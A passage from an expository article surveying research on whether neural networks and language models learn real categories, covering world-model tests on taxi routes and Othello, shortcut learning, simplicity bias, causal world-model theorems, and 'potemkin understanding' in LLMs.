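In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used data whose underlying rules were a street map. They took the start and end points of real New York taxi rides and generated routes between intersections. Each training example named a start and a destination, then listed directions such as north or east. The network never received the map, which represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

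They trained separate networks on shortest routes, on shortest routes under varying traffic, and on random wandering. For pairs of places the first network had not seen together, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Nearly every turn it predicted was legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its representation 91% of the time.

A high rate of legal moves can mislead. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs, until all the columns are full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are so rarely full. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that predicted the legal next moves without any error would have recovered the rules. The example shows that a network can come very close to perfect prediction without having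 recovered any of the rules.

They therefore looked at whole continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the driver has the same options after both, so the network should accept the same continuations. The compression test checks this. The distinction test uses routes that end in different situations, where the network should accept some continuations after one route but not the other. The table gives the precision and recall of the differences the network makes in the distinction test.

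| Training routes | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For the compression test, the researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted even one disagreement as a failure, so a score of 0.10 doesn't mean that the network was wrong about 90% of the streets.

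Vafa and colleagues mapped the streets implied by thousands of routes from the network trained on random wandering, using real streets wherever possible and adding a false one only when a route required it. Some streets on the map were labelled "northwest" but ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they made a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, and it was much closer to the real street map. So the network's errors were not just occasional slips in an otherwise accurate representation of the streets.

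The networks performed worse when they were forced to take detours. At each turn, the researchers replaced the network's choice, with a certain probability, with another legal turn and let it continue. When that probability was 1%, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. The training routes averaged about 40 directions, so roughly two-thirds of trips would have had no detour, and a single detour must usually have been enough to make a route invalid.

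The network trained on wandering routes did far better, and 74% of its routes were valid even when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns. Its training data contained many more routes and often included drivers in odd places, whereas the other networks were trained only on drivers who never made a mistake.

### A puzzle that is already solved

The same failure appears in a much smaller model, where it is easy to check by hand. In the 15-puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) wrote each solution as a sentence. The first 16 symbols give the starting board, each later symbol names the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the end. He used an ordinary program to solve a million randomly generated boards, then trained a small GPT, a type of transformer,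 to predict the next symbol in the resulting sentences.

On 2,996 of 3,000 new boards, the model made exactly the same moves as the program. It solved two of the other four with different moves and failed on two. Memorization can't explain this accuracy, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion solvable arrangements.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few moves before trying to move a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

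Bhatia's explanation is that easy boards were missing from the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none.

But in another sense the model had met the solved board a million times, because every training solution ends there. It correctly wrote a full stop when the board came after a long list of moves, but carried on playing when the same board came first. The compression test is designed to catch this kind of error, where a model continues two sequences differently even though they lead to the same state. The model may have learned to recognise the end of a solution by some proxy, such as the last few moves that the program usually makes. This demonstration used one small model, so it doesn't show how larger ones behave, but it does show that a near-perfect score on random boards is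 weak evidence that a model has the category "solved".

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best evidence on the other side comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A player has to know the colours on the board to know which moves are legal.

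In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules, the disc colours or a board. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time, although a quarter of all possible games were new to it.

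They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe with one hidden layer classified squares as black, white or empty with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they edited its internal values. For example, if the probe classified square E6 as white, they adjusted the values little by little until it classified the square as black. They left the list of moves unchanged and let the network finish its prediction.

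The predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. On average, 0.12 moves per position were wrong or missing, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average was 0.06 errors. The network couldn't have memorised the right moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that its predictions depended on something like a board.

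Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, which failed, with errors above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that those probes had used the wrong categories. The network sorts discs into "mine" and "yours", according to whose turn it is, and a linear probe that uses these categories can easily read the board. Sorting discs this way makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven different language models trained on the game also learned the layout of the board, and that they learned very similar features.

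An Othello-GPT network trained on random games also passed the tests from the taxi study. Vafa and colleagues found that it scored 0.98 for compression and that detours barely affected its performance. A second network, which Li and colleagues had trained on championship games, scored 0.00 for compression, and only 5% of its games were legal with random detours at 10% of its moves. Strong players avoid most of the positions that random play reaches, so this network had seen a narrower range of boards. It had also seen far fewer games, about 112,000, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

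Even the successful network may not use one general rule to work out the board. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which found that the network's internal computations look like a large collection of separate rules. One rule might cover a single corner of the board and a single direction of capture. This is compatible with the experiments on edited boards, because many local rules together can produce the right board nearly every time. But a rule learned for one part of the board may not help with another.

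The inductive bias probe produced less favourable results for Othello than the edits had. Vafa and colleagues applied it to newly trained Othello networks, including a transformer that scored 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them. A transformer with no training on Othello moves scored 0.71 and 0.84. The boards that the trained networks confused tended to have the same legal moves. Another network, fine-tuned to draw the whole board, often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. Its original training had rewarded legal moves, and it had learned enough of the board to find them.

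However, a low score for distinguishing boards is ambiguous. The probe's answers are random, so a learner may be able to tell two boards apart but still give both the same answer because they look alike. Training on moves clearly helped on more natural tasks. The transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not been trained to predict moves.

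## Why does training leave basic categories out?

The Othello networks tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves because their training rewarded them only for predicting legal moves. More generally, even a perfect predictor can do without many distinctions that people find obvious, and we can work out which distinctions it does need.

### What a perfect predictor can ignore

Suppose a network receives an input *x*, gives a probability *q*(*y*) to each possible answer *y*, and learns with the same loss as the image classifiers, −log *q*(*y*) for the right answer. If *P*(*y* | *x*) is the true probability of each answer given the input, the average loss on that input is

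−Σ *P*(*y* | *x*) · log *q*(*y*).

For an input *x*, the expected loss is smallest when the predicted distribution *q*(*y*) equals *P*(*y* | *x*). If two inputs have the same *P*(*y* | *x*), the same prediction is best for both, so the network can treat them as identical.

Suppose a network forecasts whether the next price move will be up or down. It trains on order books for a bank's shares and for cocoa futures, which are contracts to buy or sell cocoa later. It then receives one book of each kind, both with a 62% chance of a rise. The best forecast is 62% for both, with an average loss of 0.664 (using natural logarithms). A network that could also identify which book was for cocoa would have the same loss.

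Now suppose the chance of a rise is really 70% for the cocoa book and 54% for the bank book, and the two are equally common. A network that treats them alike still does best by predicting 62%, and its loss is still 0.664. A network that separates them gets 0.650, so training rewards the distinction, but only slightly. If the score counts only correct answers, training doesn't reward it at all, because "up" is the best guess for both books. A network can also separate the books by some difference between them, such as how fast orders arrive, without learning anything else about cocoa.

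A real network may still keep information it doesn't need, since the loss does not penalise it for doing so. SigLIP and CapPa, for example, held broad distinctions between objects in an easily readable form while giving them little weight. But *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites two studies in which trained networks came to ignore features that did not help to separate the classes. We can derive what information a network could discard without increasing its loss, but we need a test such as a probe to find out whether it has discarded it.

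### A proxy that is right 99.9% of the time

A network may also fail to learn a category that does matter to its task, if the training data contain a good enough proxy. Suppose a network at a recycling plant has to separate equal numbers of glass and plastic bottles. The glass bottles are nearly always green and the plastic ones nearly always clear, so the network sorts by colour. If a share *p* of the bottles have the colour typical of the other material, the network missorts exactly those bottles, and its accuracy is 1 − *p*.

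If one bottle in a thousand is an exception, *p* is 0.001 and the network is right 99.9% of the time. If a drinks company then switches to clear glass and *p* rises to 0.3, accuracy drops to 70% even though the network has not changed.

An ordinary test would not have given much warning. Researchers usually test a network on examples set aside at random from the same data, so *p* is the same in the test as in training. In a test of 1,000 bottles we would expect one exception, and the chance of getting none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In a test of 10,000 bottles the colour rule would make about ten mistakes. But if dirt and bad lighting cause another 200, the accuracy is 97.9% instead of 98.0%, and nobody would investigate the difference. If the plant's data contain no exceptions, a random test of any size will miss the problem.

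The training loss gives little reason to learn the material either. A network that guesses has an average loss of log 2, or 0.693. A network that knows only the colour, and gives its answer a probability of 1 − *p*, has an average loss of

−(1 − *p*) · log(1 − *p*) − *p* · log *p*,

which is 0.0079 when *p* is 0.001. Colour alone therefore removes almost 99% of the loss, and learning to tell glass from plastic could remove only the last 1%.

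The network can remove that last 1% without learning the category. A million training bottles include only about 1,000 exceptions, and a large network may memorise the scratches and labels on each one. KataGo's training had a similar weakness, since rings are rare in normal games and misjudging them added little to the training loss.

If *p* had been 0.3 from the start, the colour rule would have left a loss of 0.61. Training would then have strongly rewarded something better, and the same network might have learned about glass.

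### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, would call the colour rule a shortcut. A shortcut is a rule that works on new data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing on pictures that broke it.

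At least three rules fit the training pictures. A network could classify them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Most people would use shape, but nothing in the data favours it. The network's design also affects which rules it can learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over a picture, could not have used position.

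Photographs contain shortcuts too. Cows usually stand on grass, and networks have failed to recognise a cow on a beach. One network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Another, built to detect pneumonia in X-rays, relied partly on signs of which hospital had taken them.

Texture is a less obvious case than grass because it really is an attribute of the animal. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. People can see the cat's outline, but standard networks classify it as an elephant. The mistake is to treat texture as the whole definition. Geirhos and colleagues connect this mistake with training, which rewards any feature that separates the labels, so a network never has to learn how the attributes of a typical cat fit together. They also doubt that larger datasets solve the problem, because cows stand on grass in large photo collections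 too.

When several rules fit the data equally well, the data don't determine which one a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Suppose the recycling plant trains two copies of its network from different random starting values. Both score 99.9%, but one has learned to sort by colour and the other by the shape of the bottle's neck. The plant's manager has no reason to prefer either copy, but when clear glass arrives, the copy that sorts by colour fails while the other works as well as before.

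Underspecification is a problem even if the network happens to learn the right rule. The manager may have a network that recognises glass, but she cannot tell this from the test score.

### A preference for simple features

Chance alone doesn't determine which rule a network learns. Shah and colleagues tested whether networks prefer simple features, defining a feature as simpler if it takes fewer cuts to separate two classes of examples along a line. If one class is entirely on the left and the other on the right, one cut separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands, separating them takes four cuts.

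They then made pictures with two halves. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but digits are much simpler to tell apart than vehicles. Shah and colleagues trained four well-known kinds of image network on 50,000 of these pictures, and all four learned to classify them perfectly.

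To find out which half of each picture the networks used, the researchers replaced one half at a time with the same half of a random picture. Swapping in random vehicles didn't change the networks' answers, but swapping in random digits reduced them to guessing. One of the four networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when it trained on the vehicles alone. It could learn to tell cars from trucks, but didn't when it could use the digit instead.

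These networks could ignore the vehicles without losing accuracy, because the digit always gave the right answer. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues generated data for which using the complex features would have improved accuracy. One simple feature gave the right answer 95% of the time, while many complex features, each needing six cuts, always gave it. Six networks of different sizes depended entirely on the simple feature and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. When the researchers removed that feature, networks of the same sizes learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

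The networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their own training examples, well above the 95% they could have reached using the simple feature alone. They had evidently fitted most of the exceptions one by one, like the recycling network that memorises scratches, without learning any of the features that would have explained them.

A feature that is simple for a network may not be simple for a person. Many toddlers can point out a truck before they know what a zero is. But handwritten zeros and ones are easier for a network to tell apart because they differ in roughly the same pixels each time, while trucks vary in colour, angle and background. A basic category can therefore be one of the more complex features for a network to learn, and the network will rely on a simpler feature whenever one predicts the label almost as well.

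Combining several networks and training on inputs altered to cause mistakes are two common ways of making networks more reliable, but neither removed the bias toward simple features. However, Shah and colleagues designed their data to bring the bias out, and they only conjecture that it is equally strong elsewhere. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial datasets, where it is easy to say what counts as a feature. They define the bias more generally and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that the bias can do harm without any obvious shortcut in the data. Even if two groups are equally common, a network may do worse on the group whose examples are more complex for it.

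### Gradient starvation

A network stops at colour, even though using the material as well would lower its loss, partly because learning the first feature weakens the training signal for the others.

Training changes a network in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With the loss used above, each example pulls the network towards the right answer with a strength of 1 minus the probability the network already gives that answer. The strength is 0.5 when that probability is 50% and 0.001 when it is 99.9%.

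In a simplified example, 999 of 1,000 bottles follow the colour rule, and the material is a single feature that is equally clear in every bottle. At the start, the network gives each answer a 50% probability, so the bottles pull it towards using the material with a total strength of 500. Once it has learned the colour rule, the 999 ordinary bottles pull with a strength of 0.001 each and the exception with 0.999, for a total of about 2. The material is still just as informative, but the pull towards using it is about 250 times weaker.

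*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general account and a small demonstration. The researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both horizontal and vertical position to draw a curved boundary. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line fitted between the groups with a margin of 0.1, the network relied only on horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimisation method and several standard remedies did not restore the curved boundary.

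They also proved, for a simplified network with two linked features, that making the stronger feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Their remedy is to add a penalty to the loss,

loss = −log *q*(*y*) + (*λ*/2) · *ŷ*²,

where *ŷ* is the network's raw score before it becomes a probability, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages extreme confidence. In the recycling example, ordinary bottles would then go on pulling the network towards the material after it had learned the colour. In the demonstration with points, the penalty restored the curved boundary.

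Gradient starvation can also be useful, because a network that doesn't use the weaker features is less likely to overfit if the strong feature stays reliable. For example, if all the glass a sorting plant will receive is green, the plant loses no accuracy by identifying glass by its colour.

### Right answers from scattered pieces

In the examples so far, the missing category has led the network to give at least a few wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that networks can have poor representations even when their answers are right. They question the belief that representations improve as networks grow, and propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. In a fractured representation, a network handles one regularity through several separate, redundant pieces. The pieces are entangled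 if they also affect unrelated behaviour.

A payroll program may have the same fault. Suppose it has a separate copy of the overtime rule for each department instead of one for the whole firm, and every payslip is correct. When the law changes, someone updates the warehouse's copy, but the drivers still get the old rate. This duplication is fracture. If the update also changes the warehouse's holiday pay, the overtime and holiday pay calculations were entangled.

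This is a hypothesis about how networks usually turn out, and it needs evidence from many kinds of network. Some of the earlier cases would fit it. Othello-GPT seems to work out the board through many local rules, and KataGo's defence against some rings did not carry over to others. But neither result comes from a test of this hypothesis, and other explanations are possible.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains why such faults are hard to find. Two representations can agree on all the observed data and still disagree when someone changes part of the process that produces it. Until the law changes, nobody can tell from the payslips which of the two kinds of payroll program produced them.

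### When an agent must know what causes what

Many scores are compatible with a missing category, but one kind of success can rule one out. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. A causal model records which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict what happens when someone intervenes.

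The proof assumes that the environment consists of variables with a limited number of possible values, and that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. A weather forecaster meets this second condition because forecasts don't change the weather, but a driver does not. The best decision must also depend on how likely different situations are. The agent learns what has changed and must decide well without practice in the new conditions.

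The changes may fix any variable or alter it in a way that does not depend on the others, and they include random mixtures of these. Richens and Everitt show that for almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's best decisions under all these changes determine the whole causal model of the variables that matter to its payoff. Exceptions occur only when the probabilities or payoffs are finely tuned.

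The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a program decides each evening whether to cover a farmer's plants. Covering them costs 3, and frost on uncovered plants costs 10, so covering is worthwhile if the chance of frost is above 30%. A tester wants to find *r*, the chance of frost when something clears the sky.

The tester asks the program what it would do if a machine cleared the sky with probability *q* and otherwise prevented frost. The chance of frost is then *q* · *r*, where *r* is the chance of frost under a clear sky. If the program covers the plants once the chance of frost reaches 0.3, and it starts doing so when *q* reaches 0.5, then 0.5 · *r* = 0.3, so *r* is 0.6. Similar questions about a machine that makes clouds might give 0.1. The tester now knows that the sky affects frost, and by how much, although she has only asked about covers.

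If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the model is approximate. When the agent's losses are small, the model's errors grow in proportion to them, and it may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

They conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean a causal model. The theorem applies only to robust agents. A network that sorts bottles by colour fails as soon as somebody changes the colour of the glass, so the theorem does not imply that it understands anything. The theorem also does not imply that an agent must learn about variables that never affect its payoff. If frost harms all the plants equally, the frost program can decide perfectly without any information about what kind of plants are under the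 covers.

More training data will not always help a system meet the conditions. Records of how two variables vary together generally don't show which one affects the other. A network may learn perfectly how often clear skies and frost occur together and still have no basis for predicting whether frost will form when a machine clears the sky.

### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *General agents contain world models*, about agents that face new goals in an environment that stays the same. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's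 depth.

The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Then someone who knows only how the agent acts can estimate each probability *P* in the environment with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with probability 0.7. An observer offers it two ways to succeed over the next 100 pushes. It can raise its left arm first and then get at most *k* openings, or raise its right arm first and then get more than *k*. It must choose before touching the door. A perfect robot raises its right arm when *k* is small and switches to its left when *k* reaches 70, because 70 is the middle of the likely results. By varying *k* and watching which arm the robot raises, the observer can therefore work out how often the door opens.

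A test with 100 pushes has a depth of 201. At that depth, the formula limits the error to at most 0.046 for a perfect robot and 0.065 for one that succeeds only half as often as it could. So even a rather unsuccessful agent needs a fairly accurate model to pursue goals this long.

However, a robot can be very capable and still have learned nothing about exceptions as rare as the green plastic bottles. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, the error limit for a perfect robot is about 0.003, three times the probability itself. The robot could therefore treat the door as permanently shut and still meet the requirement.

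The result also does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. Suppose a robot has to open a door immediately and can try either of two equally sticky doors. Either choice is optimal whether the doors open 1% or 99% of the time, so the robot's choice doesn't reveal the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals places no bounds on the probabilities.

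KataGo looks many moves ahead, but it is not a counterexample to the theorem. The theorem applies only to systems that are competent at many goals, and KataGo has just one, winning at Go.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then estimated the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices. In tests at a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model, but not that agents develop one without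 being built to.

An agent needs more knowledge to handle new environments than to handle new goals. If it knows what follows each action, it can plan for any goal, but it may not know which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. Researchers have since tried to relax the assumptions of both results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that see only part of their environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a version of the 2024 result for agents whose decisions do affect their environment.

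Both theorems start from variables or states that the researcher has already chosen. The observer gives the robot goals stated in terms of open and shut doors, and the robot can act on them, so it must already respond to the difference between the two in some way. The theorem then implies that a capable robot has learned how often the door opens. It doesn't explain how a system that starts from camera images would come to group them by whether the door is open or shut.

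## Do language models, which can define the categories, also use them?

A system that learns from camera images or order books has to find its own way of grouping things. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its training text names almost every category that has a common name and defines many of them. People who write about lizards often mention that they are animals, for example, and people who write about stock exchanges explain what a share is. When a language model fails to apply a category, the reason is therefore rarely that its training text lacked the information.

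The Go-playing language model misjudged atari even though it had seen the word in training, so exposure to a word is not enough for a model to apply the category correctly. General-purpose models can usually define the word too, and researchers have tested whether they then apply the category they have just defined.

### Why exams work for people

An examiner can ask a student twenty questions about game theory and infer how the student would answer thousands of others. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku he writes, so one well-chosen question reveals the misunderstanding.

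The paper defines *X* as all the texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives a text in *X* a 1 if it is valid under that interpretation and a 0 if it isn't, and only one interpretation is correct. A keystone is a minimal set of texts chosen so that every mistaken interpretation people have misjudges at least one of them. A person who judges all the texts in the keystone correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation.

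Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways: as 5-7-5, as 5-8-5, or as any three short lines. A single 5-8-5 poem about a frog is then a keystone, a sufficient test of whether a person understands the concept, because only people with the correct interpretation reject it. But a language model might have a fourth interpretation that no person has, in which a haiku is any 5-7-5 poem or any poem about snow. The model would pass the test by rejecting the frog poem, then accept a seven-line poem about snow. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

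An exam written for people is therefore sure to test a model's understanding of a concept only if the model misunderstands it in the same ways people do. This argument doesn't show that models make mistakes that people don't, so Mancoridis and colleagues also measured how often this happens.

### Define, then use

They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven language models from 2024 and early 2025 defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. Whenever a model's definition was correct, they gave it three kinds of task with the same concept:

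- *Classify*: decide whether a given text is an example of the concept.
- *Generate*: write an example that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity".
- *Edit*: change a text so that it becomes an example or stops being one, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked whether it rhymed, answered that it didn't.

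The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly.

| Model | Classify (error rate doubled) | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
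| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| *All models* | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for the yes-or-no classification questions so that 1 would correspond to guessing, which gets half of them wrong. A reported rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 28% of the questions wrong. The other two columns are ordinary error rates.

### Would people do better?

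The study's weakest part is its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, and they support this with selected errors that people who understood the concept would not make, but they didn't give the tasks to a group of people. Some of the tasks look hard for anyone. In one, the model had to invent a game with a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Many students who can define the term might fail this too. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory task of this type, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed to write an example of a psychological bias.

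For the biases, the models had trouble mostly with classification, which meant deciding whether posts from an internet forum showed a given bias. The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Some of the posts were probably borderline, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable disagreements.

Some failures on the literary techniques may instead come from poor inputs, even though the model can recite the definitions. Rhyme, metre and syllables depend on sound, which spelling can misrepresent: "cough" and "bough" look as if they should rhyme. A language model trained only on text has just the spelling and whatever people have written about pronunciation.

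Another objection is that giving a definition is too easy a test. We might not believe that a student understands the quadratic formula until she has used it a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tried requiring models to classify several examples correctly, as well as give the definition, to pass. With this stricter test, results on further questions improved only modestly, so adding a few examples would not have solved the problem.

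### Models that disagree with themselves

A model may fail to use a concept because it has a consistent but wrong idea of it, or because its answers don't follow any single idea. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they asked each model whether each text it had written was an example.

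GPT-4o contradicted itself on about 32% of its own texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 30%, DeepSeek-R1 on about 2%, and o3-mini on fewer than 2%. Yet DeepSeek-R1 misclassified almost a quarter of the examples in the main test. Incoherence is therefore a good explanation for GPT-4o's mistakes but a poor one for DeepSeek-R1's, unless DeepSeek-R1's own texts were easier to classify than those in the main test.

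Mancoridis and colleagues also built a test that needs no human judges. After a model answers an exam question correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them and grades its own answers. It also grades versions of the answers in which it has planted a subtle mistake. In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked this answer wrong.

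The models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses any wrong answer that the model accepts. But it also counts disagreements caused by ambiguous questions or slips in long calculations, which have little to do with understanding the concept.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Mancoridis and colleagues found that models could define a concept correctly and then use it wrongly. A model can also give the right answer without using the category the question was meant to test. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet created in 2019, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set of these puzzles built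 around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, with 30 test grids for each.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) had three models solve these puzzles and state the rules they found. The researchers sorted the rules by whether they used the intended concept, fitted the example pairs in some other way, or didn't fit the examples. The table shows percentages for models that could also write and run code.

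| Model | Right grids, puzzle as digits | Of these, rule unintended or wrong | Right grids, puzzle as image | Intended rule, puzzle as image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 28 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% of the grids right. About 7% of their right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. When o3 received the puzzles as digits, it got slightly more grids right than people did, but it used the intended concept less often.

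In the text version of a puzzle, each colour is represented by an arbitrary number from 0 to 9, and many unintended rules relied on these numbers. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

Claude Sonnet 4 used a subtler proxy in a puzzle about overlapping shapes, where the answer depends on which shape is at the bottom of the stack. It picked the colour with the lowest density, which is the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This often works because the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one.

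Suppose a blue three-by-three square covers one corner of a red four-by-four square. Red shows 12 of its 16 cells, a density of 0.75, and blue shows all 9 of its cells, a density of 1. The rule correctly picks red as the bottom shape. If the blue shape were instead a plus sign made of five cells, covering three red cells, blue's density would be 5/9, or about 0.56, and red's would be 13/16, or about 0.81. The rule would then pick blue, even though blue is on top. Anyone who knows what "bottom" means would get both cases right. Claude's rule happened to work on all the test grids for this puzzle, so its score didn't reveal the problem.

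Unintended rules were most common in puzzles about stacked shapes. When the models received these puzzles as text, about 71% of the rules they found that fitted the examples were unintended, compared with an average of about 30% across the concepts.

A model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer. Beger and colleagues compared the rules with the grids and found that they matched in over 90% of the cases they examined. This makes the rules useful evidence, but a model could still have found the grid one way and described it another. The stated rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, the rule stayed in the same group for only slightly more than half of the grids, although the overall percentages were stable.

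The comparison with people is also uneven. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for right answers, and had no rules for wrong ones. People also saw pictures instead of digits, and might look for the largest number too if they were given a page of numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that earlier claims about humanlike reasoning in models were based on scores from this same digit format, so shortcuts in that format undermine those claims regardless of how people would handle it.

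With images, however, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. About half of o3's answers contained a visual error, such as the wrong grid size or a misplaced object. A model can therefore state the right category but fail to apply it because it misread the picture, so its score understates its ability.

### Ten test grids for each puzzle

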